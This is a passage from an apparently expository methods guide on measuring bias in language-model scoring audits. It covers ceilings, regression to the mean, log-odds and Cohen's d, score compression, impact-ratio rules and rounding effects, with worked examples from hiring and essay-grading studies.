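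A ceiling can limit a model's shift even when its average score is well below the maximum. If a model gives half of the résumés 10 out of 10 and the other half 6, its average is 8, but half of the scores can't rise. A cue that would otherwise add one point to every résumé adds only half a point on average. In the ENEM audit, models gave up to 200 points for each of five skills, so an essay could reach the ceiling on one skill with a total far below 1000.

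### Choosing texts by a noisy baseline

Texts with high baseline scores usually rise less than others even without a ceiling, because of regression to the mean. An auditor who sorts texts by baseline and finds this pattern therefore can't conclude from it alone that there is a ceiling. Suppose a model gives every essay either 5 or 7 at random, averaging 6. The essays that got 5 the first time will average 6 the second time, a shift of +1, and those that got 7 will also average 6, a shift of −1. The high-scoring essays would rise less whether or not the second prompt included a cue.

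*A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* shows that this happens whenever two sets of measurements are imperfectly correlated. If both sets have the same average m and the same spread, and their correlation is r, the expected change for a text with a baseline of x is

(1 − r)(m − x)

For a text two points below average, the false shift is +0.4 if r is 0.8 but +0.1 if r is 0.95. A model with less repeatable scores can therefore appear to respond four times as strongly to a cue that has no effect on either model. If the model scores each selected text with every cue, the false shift is the same for every group and cancels out of the gaps between groups.

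Medical researchers have often faced this problem. Many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest initial pressure, but according to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, the pattern disappeared with appropriate statistical methods. Percentages make the distortion worse, because a baseline that is too low by chance increases the apparent rise, and the auditor then divides that rise by the same low baseline. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) explains why the usual tests of such percentages give misleading results. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Polymerized House-Dust-Mite Subcutaneous Immunotherapy up to 24 Months*, a study of an allergy treatment, symptom and medication scores rose by an average of 156% in the mildest patients and fell by 37%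 in the most severe. The final scores hardly depended on the initial ones, so most of this contrast came from where the patients started.

The remedy is to sort texts by one measurement and calculate the shift from another. Sunkavalli used this approach to check whether models were more severe on good essays. On the ENEM essays, models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. But some essays were in the top fifth only because their human score was too high by chance, which would make any model seem severe on them. The English essays had two human graders, so Sunkavalli sorted them by one grader's score and compared the models' scores with the other grader's. In two of the four sets, all eleven models were still relatively more severe on better essays. The third set had no such pattern, and the pattern was reversed in the fourth,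 which consisted of long narratives.

### Steps of unequal size

Even far from a ceiling, equal steps on a scale may not represent equal changes in the model's judgement. Probabilities are the clearest case. If a model answers "yes" with probability p, the log-odds are

L = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.966. The first shift is about six times as large as the second, although the cue changed the log-odds by the same amount. For a small change in log-odds, the probability changes by roughly p(1 − p) times that amount, where p is the starting probability. The shift is therefore largest when p is 0.50 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

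Scores from 1 to 10 can have the same problem. A lenient model may need much stronger evidence to raise a score from 9 to 10 than a severe one needs to raise it from 5 to 6, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011). On a 100 km journey, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h. They argue that ceilings and floors are only the most visible form of this problem.

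### Comparisons that depend on the scale

Whether a cue affects one model more than another is a question about the difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions depend on the scale of measurement. In Loftus's example, people memorise something under two conditions, and the share they can recall drops faster in one condition than in the other. This doesn't establish that the memory itself fades faster in that condition, because recall may not rise in equal steps with the quality of the stored memory. Loftus drew four possible curves linking recall to memory quality. With two of them, the memory still faded faster in the same condition. With the third, it faded equally fast in both, and with the fourth, it faded faster in the other condition.

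The same can happen when comparing models. In this made-up example, a cue raises the probability of "yes" in two models with different baselines.

| Measure of the shift | Model C: 0.50 to 0.60 | Model D: 0.90 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Per cent of baseline | 20% | 5.6% |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Share of the room left to rise | 20% | 50% |

The cue has a larger effect on model C when the shift is measured in probability or as a percentage of the baseline, and a larger effect on model D when it is measured in log-odds or as a share of the remaining distance to 100%. For an employer who wants to know how many more applicants would get an interview, probability is the useful measure, because the cue adds ten interviews per hundred applicants in C and five in D. But the cue halves the rejection rate in D, from 10% to 5%, while reducing it by a fifth in C, from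 50% to 40%.

Health researchers face the same choice between absolute and relative differences. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, describe how the difference between Black and white infant mortality in the United States fell from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988, while the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it. Both rates fell, but the relative difference grew because the white rate fell by about two thirds and the absolute difference fell by less than half.

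*Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) shows that such changes can occur even when the groups stay the same. In a hypothetical test, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail. Lowering the pass mark reduces these rates to 5% and 13%. The first three measures in the table are Scanlan's, and the log-odds follow from the same failure rates.

| Measure of the difference | High pass mark | Low pass mark |
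|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.85 | 2.60 |
| Ratio of pass rates | 1.27 | 1.09 |
| Percentage points | 17 | 8 |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.04 |

Using a more lenient model is like lowering the pass mark. If two models rate the groups equally far apart but one approves more people overall, the more lenient model will usually have the larger ratio of rejection rates. If both models approve most people, as in the table, the lenient one will have the smaller gap in percentage points. But it can have the larger gap if the stricter model approves only a small minority, because these gaps tend to be widest at intermediate approval rates.

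A larger sample doesn't solve the problem. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a study of how genes and environments combine, points out that if two effects simply add on one scale, any non-linear rescaling creates an interaction between them, which will be statistically significant given enough data. A large audit can therefore find a highly significant difference between models' shifts that would vanish on another scale.

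Some comparisons hold on every scale that preserves the order of scores. Suppose one model gives X 8 points and Y 5, while another gives them 7 and 6. Because 8 is above 7 and 5 is below 6, the first model has the larger gap on every such scale. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction, and Wagenmakers and colleagues call all other interactions removable. This result applies to scores for a single text. If gaps on different texts point in opposite directions, rescaling the scores before averaging them can change the sign of the average gap.

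Models A and B from the first example have a removable interaction. A scored X at 8.6 and Y at 8.5, while B scored X at 6.2 and Y at 5.8. B's gap of 0.4 points is four times A's gap of 0.1, so A would have the larger gap only if a point near 8.5 counted for more than four times as much as a point near 6. Treating each score's position between 1 and 10 as a probability and converting it to log-odds reduces the ratio from 4 to about 2.2, but B still has the larger gap.

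### Anthropic's log-odds measure

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, was an early attempt to deal with different starting points. It introduced the DiscrimEval questions that later audits reused. The questions cover 70 decisions, and "yes" always benefits the person. Combining each decision with nine ages, three genders and five races gave 9,450 prompts. The only model in the study was Claude 2.0, which is now very old.

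The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then converted the result to log-odds. They used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic changed the log-odds compared with a white man of 60, and called this estimate the discrimination score. Since the prompts for the reference man also stated his race, gender and age, the score measures a gap between groups, not a shift from a baseline without cues. By this measure, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating them.

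Tamkin and colleagues chose log-odds because probabilities have a ceiling and a floor. They note that if the model already says "yes" with a probability of 95%, there is little room to see discrimination in a group's favour. A discrimination score of +1.0 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 and one of 0.95 to 0.98, so a rise of 23 percentage points and a rise of 3 count as equal in log-odds.

Comparing shifts in log-odds is fair if a cue multiplies the odds of "yes" by the same factor wherever the model starts. The conversion to log-odds relies on this assumption but can't prove it. Scanlan's test is a counterexample, because the groups' average scores were half a standard deviation apart at both pass marks, yet the gap in log-odds grew from 0.85 to 1.04. The gap grew because the test scores were assumed to follow a normal distribution, while log-odds correspond to a slightly different one,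 the logistic distribution.

Log-odds can also exaggerate changes at the ends of the scale. Moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 units, over five times as much as moving from 0.50 to 0.60, but it changes fewer than one decision in a thousand. If the model always gives its most probable answer, moving from 0.95 to 0.98 changes no decisions, while moving from 0.49 to 0.51 changes every one.

The regression also assumes that the effects of race, gender and age add up. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test combinations. GPT-3.5's résumé scores would not fit this assumption. They were highest for Black women and lowest for Black men, so being Black raised the score for women and lowered it for men.

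### Dividing by the remaining room

Another correction for a ceiling is to divide a rise by the room left above the baseline:

adjusted shift = shift / (maximum − baseline)

A fall must be divided by a different number, the distance from the baseline to the minimum, and this can distort the comparison between groups. From a baseline of 9 on a 1–10 scale, a rise of 0.5 uses 50% of the room above, but a fall of 0.5 uses only 6% of the room below. Two equal and opposite shifts therefore look very different, and there is no obvious denominator for the gap between them.

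The formula also assumes that a cue uses the same share of the remaining room below the maximum, whatever the starting score. This contradicts the log-odds assumption that a cue adds the same amount to the log-odds from any starting score. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds uses about 2% of the remaining room from a probability of 0.05, 20% from 0.50 and 32% from 0.95. If a cue has a constant effect in log-odds, dividing by the remaining room makes lenient models look more responsive than severe ones.

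Stroke researchers have argued over a similar rule, that patients regain a fixed share of the ability they lost. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* defends the rule, but also shows that predicting improvement from the remaining room for improvement is mathematically equivalent to predicting the final score from the initial one. The two slopes always add up to 1, so if final scores had nothing to do with initial ones, improvement would still rise point for point with the remaining room. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* explains that the correlation between baseline and change can mislead because the change is calculated from the baseline. If shifts in an audit shrink as baselines rise, that therefore doesn't establish that dividing by the remaining room is right, since random scoring can produce the same pattern.

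A better check is to have each model score texts of widely different quality, with and without the cue, and to sort the texts by an independent measure of quality. If a model's shift stays at about 0.4 points as its baseline rises from 3 to 8, dividing the shift by the room left below the maximum score would create a difference where there was none. If the shift shrinks in proportion to that room, the correction fits that model, though perhaps not the one it is being compared with. The check is impossible for a model that scores nearly everything close to the maximum, so the choice of correction for that model rests on an assumption.

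## What happens when a model uses only a small part of the scale?

A model asked to score from 1 to 10 can give nearly everything a 7 or an 8. Its score range, the part of the scale it actually uses, is then only a point or two wide. If good and bad material deserves scores further apart than that, the model has compressed the scale. Compression differs from severity, because taking two points off every score makes a model more severe but leaves its scores just as far apart. When a model compresses the scale, a gap between groups can look small relative to the full scale but large relative to the model's score range.

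### Evidence that models compress

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve models, all now old, rated two answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 judged one answer in each pair better. On a 1–10 scale, the better answers often averaged above 8, and Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. Models often gave both answers the same score. Llama 3 70B did so in 27% of pairs on the 1–10 scale and in 43% on a 1–5 scale.

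These results suggest compression but don't prove it, since both answers in a pair may have been good. Proof requires an independent measure of quality. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses one for 258 essays by school-age learners of English. Two trained raters had given each essay a level from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. The researchers averaged the two levels, rounded halves up and compared the result with the levels that five model judges gave. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and two versions of Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

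For each judge, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated a slope, the average rise in the judge's level when the human level rises by one. The slopes ranged from 0.29 for one version of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini. The slope of one human rater's levels against the other's was 0.50.

The human slope is below 1 because the raters disagree, and random disagreement flattens a slope even if neither rater compresses the scale. As Rao and Callison-Burch point out, the comparison understates the models' compression. They measured the models against the average of two ratings, which contains less random error than a single rating. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a third rater of the same kind would have a slope of about 0.67 against that average (2 × 0.50 / 1.50), and Gemini's 0.44 is about two thirds of that.

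A flat slope can also come from poor ranking, because

slope = r × SD(model) / SD(human)

where r is the correlation between the model's levels and the human ones, and SD is the standard deviation. A model that assigned levels at random would have a slope of zero even if it used the whole scale. Poor ranking probably explains only part of the flatness here. One version of Jev had a slope of 0.37, yet its rank correlation with the raters' average was 0.481, almost the same as the 0.483 between the two raters. That comparison flatters Jev somewhat, again because the average is less noisy than one rating.

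The judges also rarely used the top of the scale. Humans labeled 36.3% of cases as level 4 or 5, while no judge gave those levels to more than 4.2%. Adding one level to every score from the same version of Jev would raise its exact agreement with the human labels from 13.4% to 50.4%. The slope would hardly change, so this would correct Jev's severity but not its compression.

How much a model compresses its scores depends on what it is judging. Luna's slope was 0.52 for syntax, the same as the raters', but 0.21 for cohesion, where the raters' was 0.44. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise reports compressed scores on subjective criteria, but much closer agreement with people on an objective one. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's compression on one task applies to another.

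### Small in points

Compression can make a biased model look fair. In this made-up example, model E spreads its scores widely. Model F gives the same scores squeezed towards their average, so every difference is 30% as large as in E. Model G compresses differences in quality as much as F does, but doesn't compress its response to the cue.

| Constructed example | SD across applicants | Gap in points | Gap divided by SD |
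|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Model F | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Model G | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.33 |

E and F put the applicants in exactly the same order, so an employer who invites the ten highest scorers would invite the same people with either model. Yet when the gap is measured in points, F looks more than three times as fair as E. E and G have equal gaps in points, although the cue counts for far more in G relative to the applicants' merits. Dividing each model's gap by the standard deviation of its scores across applicants corrects both comparisons.

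### Large in standard deviations

This division gives a standardised gap, usually called Cohen's d. It can mislead in the opposite direction, because a small enough standard deviation makes any gap look large.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, used d to compare six models in four languages. Each prompt told the model that it had decided to hire "Candidate A" and gave only the candidate's sex. The model then rated the candidate on the 100 statements of a personality questionnaire, HEXACO-100. The researchers repeated this 400 times for each sex, model and language, and converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 5. For each personality trait they calculated

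d = (average for women − average for men) / average of the two SDs

The largest differences were in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Claude Opus 4.5 in Korean had the highest d, 2.04. When people in 48 countries described their own personalities, d ranged from 0.41 in South Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. Choi and colleagues conclude that Claude's gap in Korean is five times the gap among people in South Korea.

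The paper's appendix gives the standard deviations behind these figures. The standard deviation was 0.201 for Claude in Korean and 0.367 for HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, in English. A gap of 0.1 points would therefore give a d of about 0.50 for Claude but only 0.27 for HyperCLOVA X. The last column shows each gap in points, calculated by multiplying the published d by its standard deviation.

| Model and language | d | SD | Gap in points |
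|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Korean | 2.04 | 0.201 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, English | 1.76 | 0.244 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Japanese | 1.72 | 0.306 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 1.49 | 0.279 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 0.80 | 0.212 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Japanese | 0.69 | 0.345 | 0.24 |
| HyperCLOVA X, English | 0.06 | 0.367 | 0.02 |

Claude in Korean has the highest d of all 24 combinations of model and language, but only the fifth-largest gap in points. Its gap in points is the same in Korean and English, and its d is much higher in Korean only because its answers vary less in that language. The higher d could therefore be misread as a sign that prompting in Korean makes the stereotype stronger. The broad contrast between Claude and HyperCLOVA X holds on both measures, since Claude's gap of 0.41 points is about 18 times HyperCLOVA X's 0.02.

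Choi and colleagues worried that Gemini had a lower d than Claude and GPT because its answers covered a narrow range. They recalculated the gaps with a different standard deviation and in raw points, and Gemini still came below the other two. They conclude that a narrow range alone doesn't explain the result, though they can't fully rule out some effect. The standard deviations support the first part of this conclusion, since their averages over the four languages are nearly identical for the three models (0.26). Gemini's lower d therefore reflects smaller gaps in points. But none of these checks can show whether those gaps are small because Gemini stereotypes less or because it compresses all its answers.

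### Which standard deviation?

A standard deviation can describe at least three kinds of variation in an audit, and each gives a different d.

A model's scores may vary across applicants. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an early version of their hiring audit, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) divided score gaps by an estimate of this variation. The result, d, shows how much a cue matters compared with the ordinary differences between applicants.

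The scores may also vary across repeated runs of the same prompt. Choi and colleagues used this variation to calculate d because their prompts described no individual applicants who could differ. Their d therefore measures the size of the gap relative to the model's own randomness.

A third possibility is to score each résumé with both cues, subtract one score from the other and take the standard deviation of these paired differences. If scores under both cues have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, then

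SD(differences) = SD × √(2(1 − r))

With a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation of the differences is only a fifth of the standard deviation of scores across applicants. A d based on the standard deviation of the differences measures how consistently the cue moves scores from one résumé to the next. The made-up figures below could all describe one model with a gap of 0.1 points.

| Variation measured | SD | d |
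|---|---|---|
| Across applicants | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| Paired differences | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Across repeated runs | 0.05 | 2.0 |

By the usual rules of thumb, which call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, the same gap is anything from negligible to enormous.

The standard deviation across runs is the least suitable for comparing models, because it depends on how repeatable their answers are. Girrbach and colleagues asked for each score ten times and found that the steadiest models gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least steady 40–50%. For the same gap in points, a steadier model gets a higher d and looks more biased. If a model gave the same answer every time, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be undefined. An auditor could also raise d by choosing settings that make the answers less random.

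Averaging several answers raises d in a similar way. The Emotionality score averages the answers to 16 statements. For Claude in Korean, the d of the individual statements averaged 0.71 and never exceeded 1.03, yet the d of their combined score was 2.04. The average gap was 0.41 points in both cases. Averaging partly cancelled out the random variation in the separate answers, which shrank the standard deviation but not the gap.

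These choices also affect the comparison with people. The human figures are scaled by how much people differ from each other, while Claude's are scaled by how much its own repeated answers differ. If Korean adults' emotionality scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, for example, the human d of 0.41 would be a gap of 0.25 points. Claude's gap of 0.41 points would then be 1.7 times as large, instead of five times. Choi and colleagues caution that the two sets of data don't measure the same thing, because the people described themselves and the models described a stranger.

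### When a small gap changes many decisions

Small gaps can matter in a model that uses a narrow range of scores, so they shouldn't all be dismissed as an effect of division. If an employer selects applicants by score, a narrow range puts many of them close to the cut-off, where a small difference in score can change who is selected.

Suppose that scores in two equally large groups follow a normal distribution, that the groups' averages differ by 0.2 points, and that the cut-off is the average of all scores. The difference between the groups' selection rates is

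2Φ(gap / 2σ) − 1

where σ is the standard deviation across applicants within each group and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the employer selects 54% of one group and 46% of the other, a difference of 8 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the rates are 63% and 37%, and the difference is 26 points. The gap in points is identical.

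In the GPT-3.5 audit by An and colleagues, score gaps of less than half a point out of 100 changed pass rates by more than a percentage point.

Whether a small gap matters therefore depends on how the employer uses the scores. Take the model with a standard deviation of 0.3 and suppose that its average score is 8.2:

- If the employer invites everyone who scores at least 7, nearly all applicants in both groups pass and the gap has almost no effect.
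- If the employer invites the better half, the difference is 26 percentage points, and the gap divided by the standard deviation across applicants is the informative measure.
- If the employer adds an unrelated interview score with a standard deviation of 1.0 and then invites the better half, the difference falls to about 8 points, because the interview now decides most cases.
- If each point is worth $1,000 in starting salary, the gap costs one group $200 per person on average, however widely the scores spread, and raw points are the right measure.

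Auditors who don't know the decision rule can't settle on one of these measures. They can report the gap in points and the standard deviation across applicants, so that readers can estimate the other measures.

### The four-fifths rule

Employment regulators usually compare selection rates, not scores. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by another's. Gaebler and colleagues describe the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths" rule as flagging ratios of 80% or lower.

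In the example above, the model with a standard deviation of 1.0 has a ratio of 0.85 and passes, while the one with 0.3 has a ratio of 0.59 and fails. The ratio therefore reflects an effect of compression that the gap in points does not show. But the ratio also depends on how many people the employer selects overall, for the same reason that it changed with the pass mark in Scanlan's test. The table keeps the gap at 0.2 and the standard deviation at 1.0.

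| Share selected overall | Favoured group | Other group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 3.5 points | 0.96 |
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 8.0 points | 0.85 |
| 10% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 3.5 points | 0.70 |

The model fails the rule only when the employer is very selective, so two audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions if they assumed different cut-offs.

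Gaebler and colleagues encountered this problem with real applications. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"), and calculated impact ratios for three cut-offs. When only applicants rated 5 counted as selected, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants, and women did better than men. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and men and women were nearly equal. With a cut-off of 3, all the groups were close to parity.

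The estimates were also imprecise. About 80 of the applicants were Hispanic and 312 were white, and 23% of all applicants received a 5. If both groups had the same chance of a 5, the ratio would fall between about 0.64 and 1.57 in 95% of samples this size, so a ratio below 0.80 could easily be due to chance. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded the research, describes a later version with 11 models in *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* and calls the impact ratios "too imprecise to draw strong conclusions".

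More applicants would have made the ratios more precise, but couldn't have shown whether the model was biased, because the groups consisted of different people, whose qualifications may have differed. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues to race and gender hardly changed the ratios. This suggests the ratios mostly reflected something else in the applications, though models could often still infer both from what was left.

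The reported preference for women and non-white candidates therefore comes from a separate test, in which eight models scored every application under each combination of four races and two genders.

### New York's median rule

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit must report impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that give scores, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's "scoring rate" as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

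Using each tool's own median removes much of the problem of different scales. Adding two points to every score, or squeezing all scores towards the middle, doesn't change who is above the median as long as it creates no ties. Models E and F would get the same impact ratio, and G would get a worse one.

But the median may be far from the employer's real cut-off. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 at the median could have a ratio of 0.70 for an employer who interviews only the top tenth of applicants. The audit also normally uses records of real applicants, so it can't separate the tool's bias from differences in qualifications.

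Small groups add a further difficulty because one person's score can change the result substantially. In the rule's example, an employer scores 168 people for "culture fit", including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom score above the median. If one of the three had scored below it, the group's impact ratio would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.67. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but this group makes up 2.4%, so the exception doesn't apply.

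When a model uses only a few scores, many applicants may share the median, which can make the impact ratio impossible to calculate. GPT-3.5 gave most of the Texas applicants a 4 or a 5, and the median was 4. Only applicants with a 5 were above the median, so the overall scoring rate would be about a quarter instead of half. If more than half had received a 5, the median would have been 5 and nobody would have scored above it. Every group's scoring rate would then be zero, and the impact ratio would be zero divided by zero.

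## When does rounding create a gap or hide one?

A model that scores applicants in whole numbers can't report a difference of a tenth of a point, even if it slightly favours one applicant. An auditor can treat the reported score as a rounded version of a more precise internal score. This is a simplification, because the model may not contain an exact number, but it explains how the same small bias can appear as a full point in one audit and not at all in another.

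Some evidence suggests that a model may make finer judgements than its scores show. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. In 3,662 pairs, both answers got the same score although the reference labels rated one higher. When asked directly which answer was better, GPT-5 almost always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

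### Two opposite errors

Suppose a model's internal judgement of a résumé is 7.45 with cue Y and 7.55 with cue X, and it rounds to the nearest whole number. It reports 7 and 8, so rounding turns a difference of 0.1 into 1. For another résumé, the judgements are 7.55 and 8.45. The model reports 8 for both, so rounding hides a difference of 0.9. An auditor who relied on the reported scores would find bias only in the first case, even though the internal difference is nine times larger in the second.

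The same thing can happen when comparing models. In this made-up example, the cues have the same effect on both models, but model J is 0.4 points more lenient.

| Constructed example | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Internal judgement with cue Y | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Internal judgement with cue X | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Internal gap | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reported scores (Y, X) | 7, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Reported gap | 1 | 0 |

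H looks biased and J looks fair only because the boundary at 7.5 falls between H's two judgements but below both of J's. Subtracting 0.4 from J's reported scores wouldn't help, since the model has already rounded them.

### When the errors average out

With many résumés, these errors can cancel. The average reported gap is

step × share of résumés that cross a boundary

where the step is the distance between neighbouring scores. If the internal judgements are spread evenly between whole numbers, a gap of 0.1 carries one résumé in ten across a boundary. Nine résumés show a gap of 0 and one shows a gap of 1, which gives the correct average of 0.1. A gap of 0.9 carries nine in ten across, and the average is again correct.

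Rounded scores give a reliable estimate of a 0.1 gap only if the audit includes many résumés and the judgements before rounding are spread out. With only ten résumés, there is a 35% chance that none crosses a rounding boundary and the reported gap is zero. With 900, the standard error from rounding is about 0.01. But if all the judgements lie between 7.6 and 8.3, adding 0.1 never changes the reported score, and the audit finds no gap no matter how many résumés it includes.

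Random variation between answers can have the same effect for a single résumé. The next table assumes that the model's judgement varies between answers according to a normal distribution, and that the auditor averages a very large number of rounded answers.

| Standard deviation between answers | Average reported gap between 7.45 and 7.55 | Average reported gap between 7.55 and 8.45 |
|---|---|---|
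| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A standard deviation of half a point removes nearly all the distortion from rounding. Measuring the gap then takes many queries, because even about 1,000 answers per cue would leave a standard error of 0.03 on it.

### Why repeating a question may add nothing

Auditors often remove this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word or number, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the researchers used this setting to make Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores of freelancers, from 0 to 10, more consistent.

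If the same request always returns a 7, a hundred repetitions contain no more information than one. They can also mislead, because their standard error is zero, which looks like perfect precision. New information has to come from different résumés, reworded prompts or random sampling. The freelancer study used many different profiles, so some of its rounding errors could still cancel out.

Some newer models don't let auditors choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any value other than the default. If an auditor compares one of them with a model run at temperature zero, the two models' scores will have different rounding errors unless the audit averages enough answers or covers enough résumés.

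### Favoured numbers

Models often leave most of a finer scale unused, so the steps between scores can stay large. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 100. Most were between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers and at 75, 85 and 95. *CBEval* (2024) found a similar preference for multiples of five in the grades for 1,000 student essays. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge used only about 20 different values between 0 and 100. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates, while the reference labels tied in 16.1%.

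When a model scores only in multiples of five, internal judgements of 77.4 and 77.6 can become 75 and 80, while 77.6 and 82.4 both become 80. In the résumé audit by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.379 points higher than white men on average. If those scores also moved in steps of five, that gap would equal about 8% of résumés moving up one step. An audit of 361,000 résumés can detect a gap that small, but an audit of 20 could easily miss it.

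Rounding can especially distort measures that count only top scores. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 41 versions of a résumé for each job, 40 with subtle social or cultural markers and one without. It calculated how often each group reached the highest score for the job, on a scale from 1 to 100. This measure treats a version just short of the top score the same as one far short of it. If the top score is 90, a tiny difference that tips a version's rounded score from 90 to 85 makes the group miss the top score for that job, while a much larger difference within the same rounding step has no effect.

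Models also favour different numbers. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four small, older models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The models rated translations from 0 to 9. After training, their scores clustered around 8 for five of the seven language pairs, although the human ratings were distributed quite differently from pair to pair. The clustering was strongest in Gemma and generally weaker in Llama and Qwen. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a Llama model gave almost everything an 8.

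A model that strongly favours 8 can give that score to résumés it would otherwise round to 7 or 9. Most differences then vanish, and the reported gap depends on the few résumés near the edge of the wider range that rounds to 8. Like compression, this can make a biased model look fair.

### Expected scores

An auditor can often recover some of the lost detail from the probabilities behind the answer. Before writing a score, a model assigns a probability to each possible token, a token being a word, part of a word or a number. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities:

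E = Σ k × p(k)

where p(k) is the probability of score k, divided by the total probability of all permitted scores so that they add up to 1. The table uses made-up probabilities for two résumés.

| Constructed example | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé 1, cue X | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.59 |
| Résumé 1, cue Y | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 7 | 7.57 |
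| Résumé 2, cue X | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8 | 8.35 |
| Résumé 2, cue Y | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8 | 7.65 |

At temperature zero, the model's scores differ by 1 for résumé 1 and are equal for résumé 2. The expected scores differ by 0.02 and 0.70, respectively. Averaging many answers sampled from the same probabilities would approach these expected scores, but with a hundred samples for résumé 1, each average would still have a standard error of about 0.06.

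*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether expected (probability-weighted) scores agree better with a model's own direct comparisons. It counted a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison disagreed about which of two answers was better, or when only one of them produced a tie. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B had conflicts in 23.32% of pairs. Expected scores reduced this to 17.08%, a 100-point scale to 17.94%, and both together to 14.89%. GPT-4o improved less, from 27.95% to 22.60%.

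Part of this improvement could come from how the study counts ties. A tied score conflicts with any clear preference, so breaking the tie at random would remove the conflict half the time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) offers better evidence that the probabilities contain real information, because it checks the results against human preferences. On a 9-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B's in 35%. Among those tied pairs, the expected score favoured the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

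Across four models and several tasks, the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. A 99-point scale reduced ties to 24% for Llama but raised them to 20% for GPT-4o, as one would expect if the model keeps giving the same few numbers.

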